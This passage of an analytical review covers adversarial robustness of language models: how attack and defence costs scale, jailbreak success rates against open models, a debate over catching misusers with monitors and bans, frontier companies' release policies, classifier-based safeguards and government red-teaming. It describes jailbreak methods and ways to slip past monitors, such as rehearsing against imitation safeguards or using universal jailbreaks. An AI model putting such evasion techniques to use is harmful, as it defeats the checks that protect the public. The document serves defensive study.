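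Capability seems to help, mainly by making deliberate training more effective. This is close to what Hendrycks and Woodside predicted, although "barely" may be too strong for film reviews. These results don't support leaving the problem to better models, and greater capability can also open up new attacks. Howe and colleagues point to a jailbreak that fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, which often works better on larger models that can read longer prompts. Gleave thought that jailbreaks resembling social engineering might get worse as models improve, but that enough adversarial training should eventually defeat the strings of odd tokens.

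### How the costs grow

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. For a fixed rate of attack success, 2% in their main example, the relation is roughly

A ∝ Dˢ

where D is the computation the defender spends on adversarial training, A is the computation the attacker needs, and s is the slope of the line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. If s is 1, doubling the defender's spending doubles the attacker's costs. If s is 0.5, the defender has to spend four times as much to double them. For spam detectors of every size they studied, s was below 1, so attackers gained if both sides doubled their spending.

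Gleave's talk had presented the relation as proportional, which is slightly more favourable to the defender, but he added that the defender was already spending orders of magnitude more than the attacker. However, the defender needs to do adversarial training only once, while the attacks in these experiments had to search afresh for each text. The defender would lose that advantage against a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can find once and use many times.

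Growth in model size may eventually shift the balance from attackers to defenders. When the compute used for defence was held fixed, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, Howe and colleagues expect that attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will take more compute than defending it. Gleave was more doubtful, saying that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance stays about the same. The trend comes from spam detectors of at most 12 billion parameters, and applying it to the largest models is a big extrapolation.

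### More computation for each answer

Developers can also make a system more capable by giving it more inference-time compute, which means letting it compute for longer before it answers. Howe and colleagues cite a January 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, which suggested that this can reliably make language models more robust.

Search in the Go program KataGo is an older way of using more computation per decision, and it stops some attacks but not others. Searching only 32 positions per move was enough to defeat the adversary that tricked KataGo into passing, but 10 million were not enough against the ring attack. The search evaluates future positions with the same neural network that misjudges rings, so looking further ahead often repeats the mistake. A language model that is wrong about which requests are dangerous might likewise reason for a long time and still reach the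 wrong answer.

A developer pays for adversarial training once, but has to pay for longer reasoning on every request, including harmless ones. KataGo's extra search took an hour per move, so it would have been impractical as a defence even if it had worked.

### Newer models under the same attacks

A newer model may resist a jailbreak because it is more capable, because its developer gave it more safety training, or because a separate classifier screens its inputs and outputs. A test of a commercial product measures the combined effect of all three. To find out what the model itself contributes, researchers need to attack it without the classifier, and preferably compare versions that differ in only one respect.

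In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured both how often attacks on small open models succeeded and how much computation the attacker needed, an idea borrowed from the "work factor" in computer security. They argue that the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts, hides how hard an attacker had to work. With a limit of ten attempts, a model that always fails on the first and one that always fails on the tenth both score 100%.

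Their tests included two generations of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used three attacks, each with ten attempts per forbidden request. The first was GCG, an automated search for odd strings of tokens. The second had another language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third used ready-made jailbreak templates.

| Model | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
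|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The newer Qwen3 model resisted GCG much better than the older models, even though it was smaller than the larger Qwen2.5 model. But it did no better against rewriting and only somewhat better against templates, and both methods take far less computation than GCG. To succeed on half the requests, rewriting needed about 31 trillion calculations against Qwen3, compared with 34 and 39 trillion against the two older models. An attacker would have no reason to use GCG when a method that takes far less computation works 98% of the time.

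Even the improvement against GCG may be smaller than it looks, because Qwen3 may only take longer to break. The attack ran for ten steps with 128 candidates each, a total of 1,280 candidate strings, which is 0.5% of the number in its standard setting.

The extra safety training also had uneven effects, making rewriting less successful but nearly doubling the success of GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through its training. Templates worked on every request before the model had learned to act as an assistant, and on 50% after it had learned from example answers. Further improving the model then made it easier to jailbreak. Templates worked on 67% of requests after training on preferences between answers, and on 90% after subsequent training on tasks with checkable results.

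Larger models again took more computation to attack, but much of the increase came from the extra computation needed to run them. To succeed on half the requests, GCG needed 20 times as many calculations against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the half-billion-parameter one. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each query takes roughly 14 times as many calculations. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 for any real improvement in robustness. The distinction matters most when the attack runs on the model owner's computers, because the owner then pays for the extra calculations.

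These results are evidence against the expectation that each generation of models will be safer by default, but the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial systems are far more capable, and their developers have put much more effort into safety training. The study is therefore better evidence that models can become more capable without becoming more robust than it is of how robust leading systems are today.

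### FAR.AI's probabilities

FAR.AI gives a 20% probability that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it will be solved later and 35% that it will never be solved. These estimates depend on what counts as solved, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sets a low bar. A system could meet it even if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. Attackers could also divert most of its resources for a while, provided this did no lasting harm and they eventually ran out of such tricks.

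FAR.AI gave "never" so much weight because better machine learning tends to help both attackers and defenders. Systems in 2040 will probably withstand attacks from 2020, but people will have invented new attacks by then. General intelligence may not be enough to make a system robust either, since humans have it and some still lose their savings or their lives to cults. But perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings. A simple program can play noughts and crosses and never lose, and FAR.AI would not have been surprised to see strict limits on how badly anyone could exploit a poker program.

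FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and capability improve as systems grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between what systems can do and what they can do reliably under attack will widen. The later experiments suggest that the gap does widen when developers rely on size alone. Adversarial training may narrow it, but developers have to choose to fund it.

The 20% therefore depends more on what developers do than on how capable their models become. A solution before transformative AI would probably require a much more efficient way to find attacks, or developers willing to spend far more on defence than attackers spend on attacks. The Go results suggest that the last part of FAR.AI's definition may be hard to meet. After nine rounds of training, adversaries were still finding new attacks, even though Go has fixed rules and only one kind of move besides passing.

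## Whether preventing catastrophic misuse requires robust models

Even if more capable models aren't automatically more robust, companies may be able to stop a jailbreak from leading to a catastrophe. Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt began arguing about this in December 2023. O'Gara thought the danger of misuse was reason enough to count adversarial robustness as AI safety research. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed with almost all of O'Gara's claims but thought companies could prevent catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

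### O'Gara's argument

O'Gara's first premise was that misuse could cause a catastrophe. People might use AI for cyberattacks, mass manipulation or weapons, and he found bioterrorism the most convincing case. Undergraduates in a class at MIT used a jailbreak, and within an hour chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and given advice on producing them. O'Gara conceded that the models of 2023 lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than a search engine. But he cited testimony to the US Congress by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems could fill in all the missing steps within two or three years unless developers took precautions.

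His second premise was that models trained to refuse still gave harmful help under attack. GCG, the automated search for odd strings of tokens, worked on 46.9% of attempts against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. Another automated attack, which got models to take on a different persona, worked on 42.5% of attempts against GPT-4 and 61.0% against Claude 2, so which model looked safer depended on the attack.

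O'Gara's third premise was that nobody would solve adversarial robustness soon, since most defences from a decade of research had been broken. His fourth was that progress was still possible, especially if researchers studied realistic attackers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious activity, block users and respond to new attacks. A defence that stops only unskilled attackers is also worth having, because most people can't invent a new attack.

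He concluded that robustness deserved more researchers and more money, alongside other measures such as removing hazardous information from training data. But in the later discussion he said it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work.

The argument also avoids Gilmer's objection that real attackers don't have to make imperceptible changes, since O'Gara's attacker can type anything and has an obvious reason to.

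### Catching the user instead

Greenblatt first replied in a comment, which he expanded in 2024 into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He imagined a small team of would-be bioterrorists who are not leading experts and would get stuck without help. An AI model gives them advice that human experts would refuse to give. He assumed they would need many hours of advice, spread over hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries, though he noted that he was not a biosecurity expert. If he is right, the company running the model has hundreds of chances to notice them.

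His plan starts by removing biology data, particularly on virology and synthetic biology, from the training of the company's main model. Scientists who need a model trained on biology would use a separate one, under stricter conditions. They would have to prove their identity, for example with a passport, and might pay five times the usual price. Several different AI monitors would check their queries and the model's answers. Some monitors might receive only the answer, and others a paraphrase of the conversation. Human experts would read the queries the monitors rated most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would ban the user permanently and report them to the FBI. It would also ban anyone it caught attempting a jailbreak.

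The bans matter because they stop attackers from working by trial and error, and the identity checks make it hard for banned users to come back under another name.

The plan fails if someone can jailbreak the model and consistently evade the monitors. An attacker might build an imitation of the company's safeguards from open models, practise on that, and hope the attack also works on the real system. Redwood Research wanted companies to hire teams of biologists and language-model experts to try this. The safeguards would pass only if these teams had a very high chance of being detected when making about 50 varied bioterrorism queries.

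### How unreliable a monitor can be

Suppose the company can afford expert review of only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. Let p be the probability that a dangerous query ends up in that 0.1%, and n the number of dangerous queries that an attack requires. If each query has the same independent chance of detection, the probability of catching the attacker before the last answer is useful is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

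In Greenblatt's example, p = 0.05 and n = 100. The chance that all 100 queries escape notice is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker 99.4% of the time even though its monitors miss 19 out of every 20 dangerous queries. An innocent biologist who asks 100 questions has about a 10% chance that an expert reads at least one of them. The biologist would then lose some privacy, but nothing else if the expert sees that the question is harmless.

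The result depends heavily on how many queries the attacker needs.

| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% detection per query | Detection per query needed for a 99.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |

A poor monitor is enough if an attacker needs 100 queries. If the attacker needs 10, the monitor must be eight times as likely to notice each one, and if a single query is enough, the company has only one chance to stop the attacker, as it does when it relies on the model to refuse. Greenblatt acknowledged that between 1 and 30 queries might be enough if a model is dangerous because it occasionally gives a very good answer, such as a strong high-level idea. He doubted that this would help a bioterrorist much but said the disagreement might depend on this point. In a report on its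 own safeguards, Anthropic expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. That is fewer than Greenblatt assumed, but still enough for repeated chances to catch an attacker to help the company considerably.

The formula also assumes that each query has a 5% chance of detection, regardless of whether earlier ones were detected. In practice, a monitor that misses one query is likely to miss similar ones. At the extreme, the monitors might catch every query from one attacker in twenty and none from the rest. They would still detect 5% of dangerous queries on average, but they would catch only 5% of attackers, whether an attack took 10 queries or 1,000.

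An attacker with a universal jailbreak that also fools the monitors would be in this position, and Anthropic's report describes highly effective universal jailbreaks as the most concerning technique. Greenblatt proposes using several different monitors, and perhaps choosing at random which ones check each query, so that no single trick works on all of them. How well this works depends on the monitors' own adversarial robustness. His plan needs less robustness than relying on a model to refuse every time, but he agreed that more robustness would help considerably.

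There may also be many attackers. If 200 people each have a 0.6% chance of success, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. Greenblatt suggested that once more than three FBI investigations were open, the company should withdraw the biology model or make detection much more reliable. If attackers came one at a time, the chance of any of the first four succeeding would be only about 2%. The rule would give less protection if many tried in the same month, since investigations take time to open.

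### What human review would cost

O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still used automated monitors. If attackers could fool them, the company would have to spend more on human reviewers or accept a higher risk. To show how much the monitors save, he estimated the cost of having people read everything.

O'Gara assumed that a ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month sends 10 queries a day, and that a reviewer takes 15 seconds to read each one. That comes to 300 queries and 1.25 hours of reading a month. Review would cost $6.25 per subscriber at wages of $5 an hour, and $18.75, nearly the whole subscription, at $15 an hour. He also considered a service as busy as Google Search, with about 3 trillion queries a year. At one cent each, reviewing them would cost $30 billion, about two-thirds of his estimate of the search business's annual profit. He thought a company that cared a lot about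 safety might pay this much, but that others would object that gun manufacturers don't have to pay to prevent murders.

If automated monitors can safely discard 99% of queries, the cost of human review falls by 99%. Greenblatt's plan has people read even fewer queries, but more carefully. If an expert who costs $100 an hour spends five minutes on each of the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, reviewing a subscriber who sends 300 queries a month costs the company about $2.50 a month. So the plan looks affordable, provided the monitors put enough of the dangerous queries in that 0.1%.

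O'Gara doubted that they would, because attacks on detection systems often succeeded at least half the time. Greenblatt replied that catching 50% was good enough, since he needed to catch only one dangerous query in twenty. He added that the attackers in those cases had probably been free to keep trying. O'Gara conceded that the monitors of the time could probably catch 5% of dangerous queries with a 0.1% false alarm rate, and that bans would likely help a lot. He still worried about new attacks, particularly on models that accept images. Greenblatt thought some of the monitors could ignore the images and judge only the text of the answer.

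By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how much better future monitors would need to be. O'Gara observed that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. He suggested an experiment in which researchers hide 100 malicious queries among a trillion ordinary ones and give the defender a fixed budget for human review. Companies have since built and tested safeguards of this general kind, with mixed results.

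### Hacking takes a different calculation

Greenblatt thought cybercrime called for different safeguards. A company can leave virology out of its main model, but it probably can't sell a good programming assistant that knows nothing about hacking. It may also be unable to check every customer's identity, which would make bans less effective. But thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expected AI to increase the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. He guessed that a company could keep total damage below $100 million if it let through no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries, so it could miss far more harmful queries than in the biology case.

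That estimate implies an average of $1,000 of damage per query, which is reasonable if each query saves a criminal a little work but less reasonable if the model can run an attack by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If one request to such a model could cause $1 million of damage, 100 requests would be enough to reach the $100 million limit. Greenblatt had limited his reasoning to models that were not "massively superhuman". As AI agents do more work per request, the number of requests becomes a worse measure of how many chances the defender gets.

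### Misuse compared with AI takeover

Greenblatt also doubted that many people should work on misuse, because he thought most researchers would better spend their time preventing a takeover by AI systems with bad aims. He argued that large-scale hacking or propaganda would take so many queries that society would probably notice before the damage became extreme, and governments could then restrict access to powerful models. He was not convinced that AI greatly increased the chance of an attack that killed more than 100 million people. Terrorists would still have to do difficult physical work, and few competent people want to kill on that scale. But he noted that many people who knew more about biology disagreed, and that some said they could not publish all their reasons because the information was dangerous.

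O'Gara replied that he had never called robustness the best choice for any particular person. He expected AI safety to grow to perhaps 10,000 people within the decade, and a project that a group of a dozen should turn down might still be worth doing in a field that size. He worried that already popular areas, such as interpretability, could not absorb so many newcomers. He added that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about AI systems causing sudden extinction. Greenblatt partly agreed, but thought this reduced the danger of an AI takeover by less than O'Gara might suppose.

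O'Gara's answer is good enough for the claim he was making, because a field can need some people on a problem even if a given researcher could do more good elsewhere. But the answer does not show that robustness deserves priority. Greenblatt thought companies had a commercial reason to work on misuse anyway, since serious harm from it would be a huge threat to their business. He did, however, expect research on catching malicious users to carry over well to AI control, which tries to prevent disasters even when an AI system is working against its developers.

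### Where neither approach helps

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Nobody monitors their queries or can ban them, and they can train the model further until it stops refusing. Redwood Research concedes that the plan does not "help at all" with such models. Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks also helps little, as O'Gara acknowledged, because the user doesn't need a jailbreak.

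Greenblatt proposed withholding the weights of models that make bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences against such weapons are strong enough or other steps in making them remain hard enough. O'Gara's case depended on closed models staying more dangerous than open ones, which he expected for the next few years. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, terrorists can use it instead, and a closed model's safeguards prevent much less harm. So for any one ability, both robustness and monitoring delay misuse by roughly the time between the first closed model to have it and the first open one. Theft of a closed model's weights could shorten that delay.

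Safeguards against users also do little about people who control the model legitimately. A head of government or an AI company who wants to seize power does not have to get past the company's monitors if he can order staff to turn them off. Robust refusal might help somewhat. If the ordinary version of a model reliably refused to help with a coup, the plotter would need a version without refusals, and the company could require several people to approve its use. But this protection comes mostly from the company's rules about who may use which version.

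### Robustness as a condition of release

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left attacks by people off its main agenda. Ten years later, its lead author wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". By then, large developers had written this kind of testing into their conditions for releasing a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. These policies typically name dangerous abilities and the protections that a model with those abilities needs.

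The most explicit condition was in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which required the company to assess, before deploying a dangerous model, whether its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic's plans from October 2024 closely resembled Greenblatt's. They combined vetting for users who needed looser restrictions, classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, with human reviewers for difficult cases. They also listed improving adversarial robustness as a subject for continuing research, so the company was not treating monitoring as a substitute for it.

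Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises classifiers "at least as robust as" the first ones it deployed for this purpose. A classifier that only keeps meeting this minimum gives less protection as attackers improve. For the industry, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Where a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, even a well-funded and well-staffed group should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably.

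Anthropic expects to meet the first of these recommendations but gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting. It also declines to commit to the industry-wide standard on its own, reasoning that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. However, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. This makes an internal search that finds no jailbreak more informative.

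Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the release of a model with dangerous abilities only after a company review finds the remaining risk "acceptable". The review can draw on test results, such as evidence that "threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". For its most serious capability levels, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. In biology, the relevant attackers have low to medium resources, so Google does not have to show that its safeguards would defeat a state weapons programme.

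Besides robustness, Google considers how many people will have access, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and whether another public model is just as capable but less well protected. If such a model exists, Google's own release adds little risk. This reasoning is correct for one release, but two companies could each cite the other's model to justify weak safeguards. Google notes that some of its protections help society only if all the relevant companies provide similar ones. It also allows for publishing a model's weights when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, although users could then remove the safeguards.

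In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes to confirm internally, and show externally, that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies this test to all the layers together, requiring that the "combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is close to Greenblatt's view, since a model that is not robust could pass if it had good monitors. Astra, the hacking-capable model, was the first to trigger the framework's toughest requirements. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI made Astra less willing to carry out harmful cyber requests and also planned to monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards.

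It is hard to know how much robustness is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post mainly about safeguards against misaligned models, objects that OpenAI does not discuss what level of assurance would be enough. Neither Anthropic's standard nor Google's sets a maximum success rate for attacks. There is a good reason for this, since the detection arithmetic shows that the same failure rate can be harmless or disastrous depending on how many queries an attack needs. But without a maximum, the company that wants to release a model decides whether it is safe enough. OpenAI may yet be more specific, as it was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

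Some of these voluntary commitments now overlap with legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, and said the framework included practices beyond what the law required. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that in September the company called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". The company wanted the discussions to cover both open and closed models.

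## How misuse safeguards have held under attack since 2025

Since 2025, AI companies and governments have published a good deal of evidence on how well misuse safeguards withstand attack, mostly about the classifiers that screen conversations. These classifiers have made jailbreaks rarer and slower to find, especially in biology and chemistry, but government testers have still got past every system they examined.

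### How a classifier safeguard works

Anthropic has published the most detailed design for a misuse safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explanations of school chemistry. The allowed list is meant to stop the classifier from blocking everything that mentions the subject.

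A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. Anthropic translated and reworded these examples, disguised some of them with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. It also collected harmless text from contractors. This produced a large set of labelled examples for training the classifiers. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

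The 2025 design used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. The other estimated, after every token the model wrote, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold, generation stopped.

A classifier with a low threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. The first prototype had very low thresholds and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues set limits on extra refusals in advance, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On one collection of ordinary conversations, the limit was half a percentage point. A claim that a classifier blocks 95% of jailbreaks therefore means little without its refusal rate on harmless requests.

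### The first results

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

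None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They knew how the system worked, and after a first submission they learned which answers had met the standard. Many of the best reports also scored well because of weaknesses in the automated grading. Very long answers, for example, could collect points through length alone without being much use to anyone building a weapon. One report seemed to answer all ten questions only because a software error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

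Sharma and colleagues then reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see what each layer of protection contributed.

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training did very little against these prompts. Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers.

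The version that Anthropic could afford to deploy used smaller classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of prepared jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, more noticeably on chemistry questions.

However, the human testers never attacked this version. The prepared jailbreaks included new ones and some aimed at classifiers, but they were fixed, so they could not be revised when they failed. Fixed tests like this one had also made most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke look stronger than they were. The 2025 paper therefore showed that one classifier system could withstand thousands of hours of human attack and that a different one was practical enough to use.

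Sharma and colleagues also made a rough model of how partial protection could stop a weapons project. Suppose the project has ten steps, each needing a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, which matches their most successful participant. In the simplest version of the calculation, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from textbooks or other models. With a universal jailbreak, the steps would not be independent.

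### A cheaper design that sees the whole conversation

Anthropic used Constitutional Classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute attacked several versions of the classifiers before the release of Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. They found a range of vulnerabilities, some after the classifiers were already in use. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers, but for a time real attackers could have exploited the vulnerabilities in the deployed versions.

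Anthropic has since measured how often such weaknesses turn up, using a bounty programme against the older design that is described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The programme set eight target questions. Participants found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning ones that answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four answered all eight, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

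In the older design, one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the answer, so harmful content could get through if each seemed harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. This made jailbreaks rarer but cost about 50% more to run.

They reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. The first stage uses little compute, checks every conversation, and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can be very cautious, because its false alarms add some computation but don't cause refusals.

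In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

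Training the probe raised a difficulty. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful answer and a harmless one start with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those words, although they are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the training error at each token t the weight

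wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where zₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum covers every token position s in the exchange. A high score means that the probe considers the exchange harmful. A position with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore treat a shared opening as harmless at little cost, while training heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

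In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with a classifier's. This combination did better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
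|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses much less compute, though its refusal rate has improved less than the paper's comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older design had already reached 0.073% in their own tests.

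The gain in robustness is also less certain than it looks in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the new system were no better than the older design, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement over the exchange classifier is weaker still, since its rate would have produced fewer than two.

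A universal jailbreak can exist even if participants in a bounty programme find none. Participants found none in the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the attacks that testers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker who can't check the answers would have trouble relying on such a model, but the difference between the two results suggests that people could find attacks that reduce accuracy less.

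### How long government testers need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best independent evidence that safeguards have improved. The institute, which has tested leading models since November 2023, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's account of the report.

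The UK AI Security Institute still found a way past every system it tested, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection also "varies substantially" between developers and kinds of misuse, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. The improvement in the best safeguards is therefore little evidence of how well the weakest work, and an attacker who can choose among models of similar ability will choose the worst protected.

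Several hours is not long for a group planning a mass killing. But the institute's testers are specialists, and the group that worried Greenblatt would probably be amateurs at breaking safeguards as well as at biology. The bans he proposed would also make it much harder to complete those hours of trial and error. The institute's figures are best read as measuring one layer of the defence he described.

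The institute later tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. So universal jailbreaks of leading models were still possible, despite improvement from one generation to the next.

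### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A much narrower jailbreak had larger consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

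According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

People disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version and that its restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in its first statement, reproduced by Willison (2026). It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration.

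These accounts are compatible. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small mistake is unlikely to let a dangerous one through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The Amazon researchers bypassed the block on requests within that margin. Schneier is right that a safeguard failed to stop something it was set to stop, and if Anthropic's comparison is sound, the failure gave attackers almost nothing new.

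Most of the evidence for that comparison comes from Anthropic, which was trying to get its model back on sale. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The company added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding. It said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

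The government and the company had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft of one after the suspension, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed another. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, the proposal gives a jailbreak from zero to three points on each of four questions:

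- how much it adds to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can put it to use
- how easily someone can discover it.

The first score limits the others, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools cannot get a high rating. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime.

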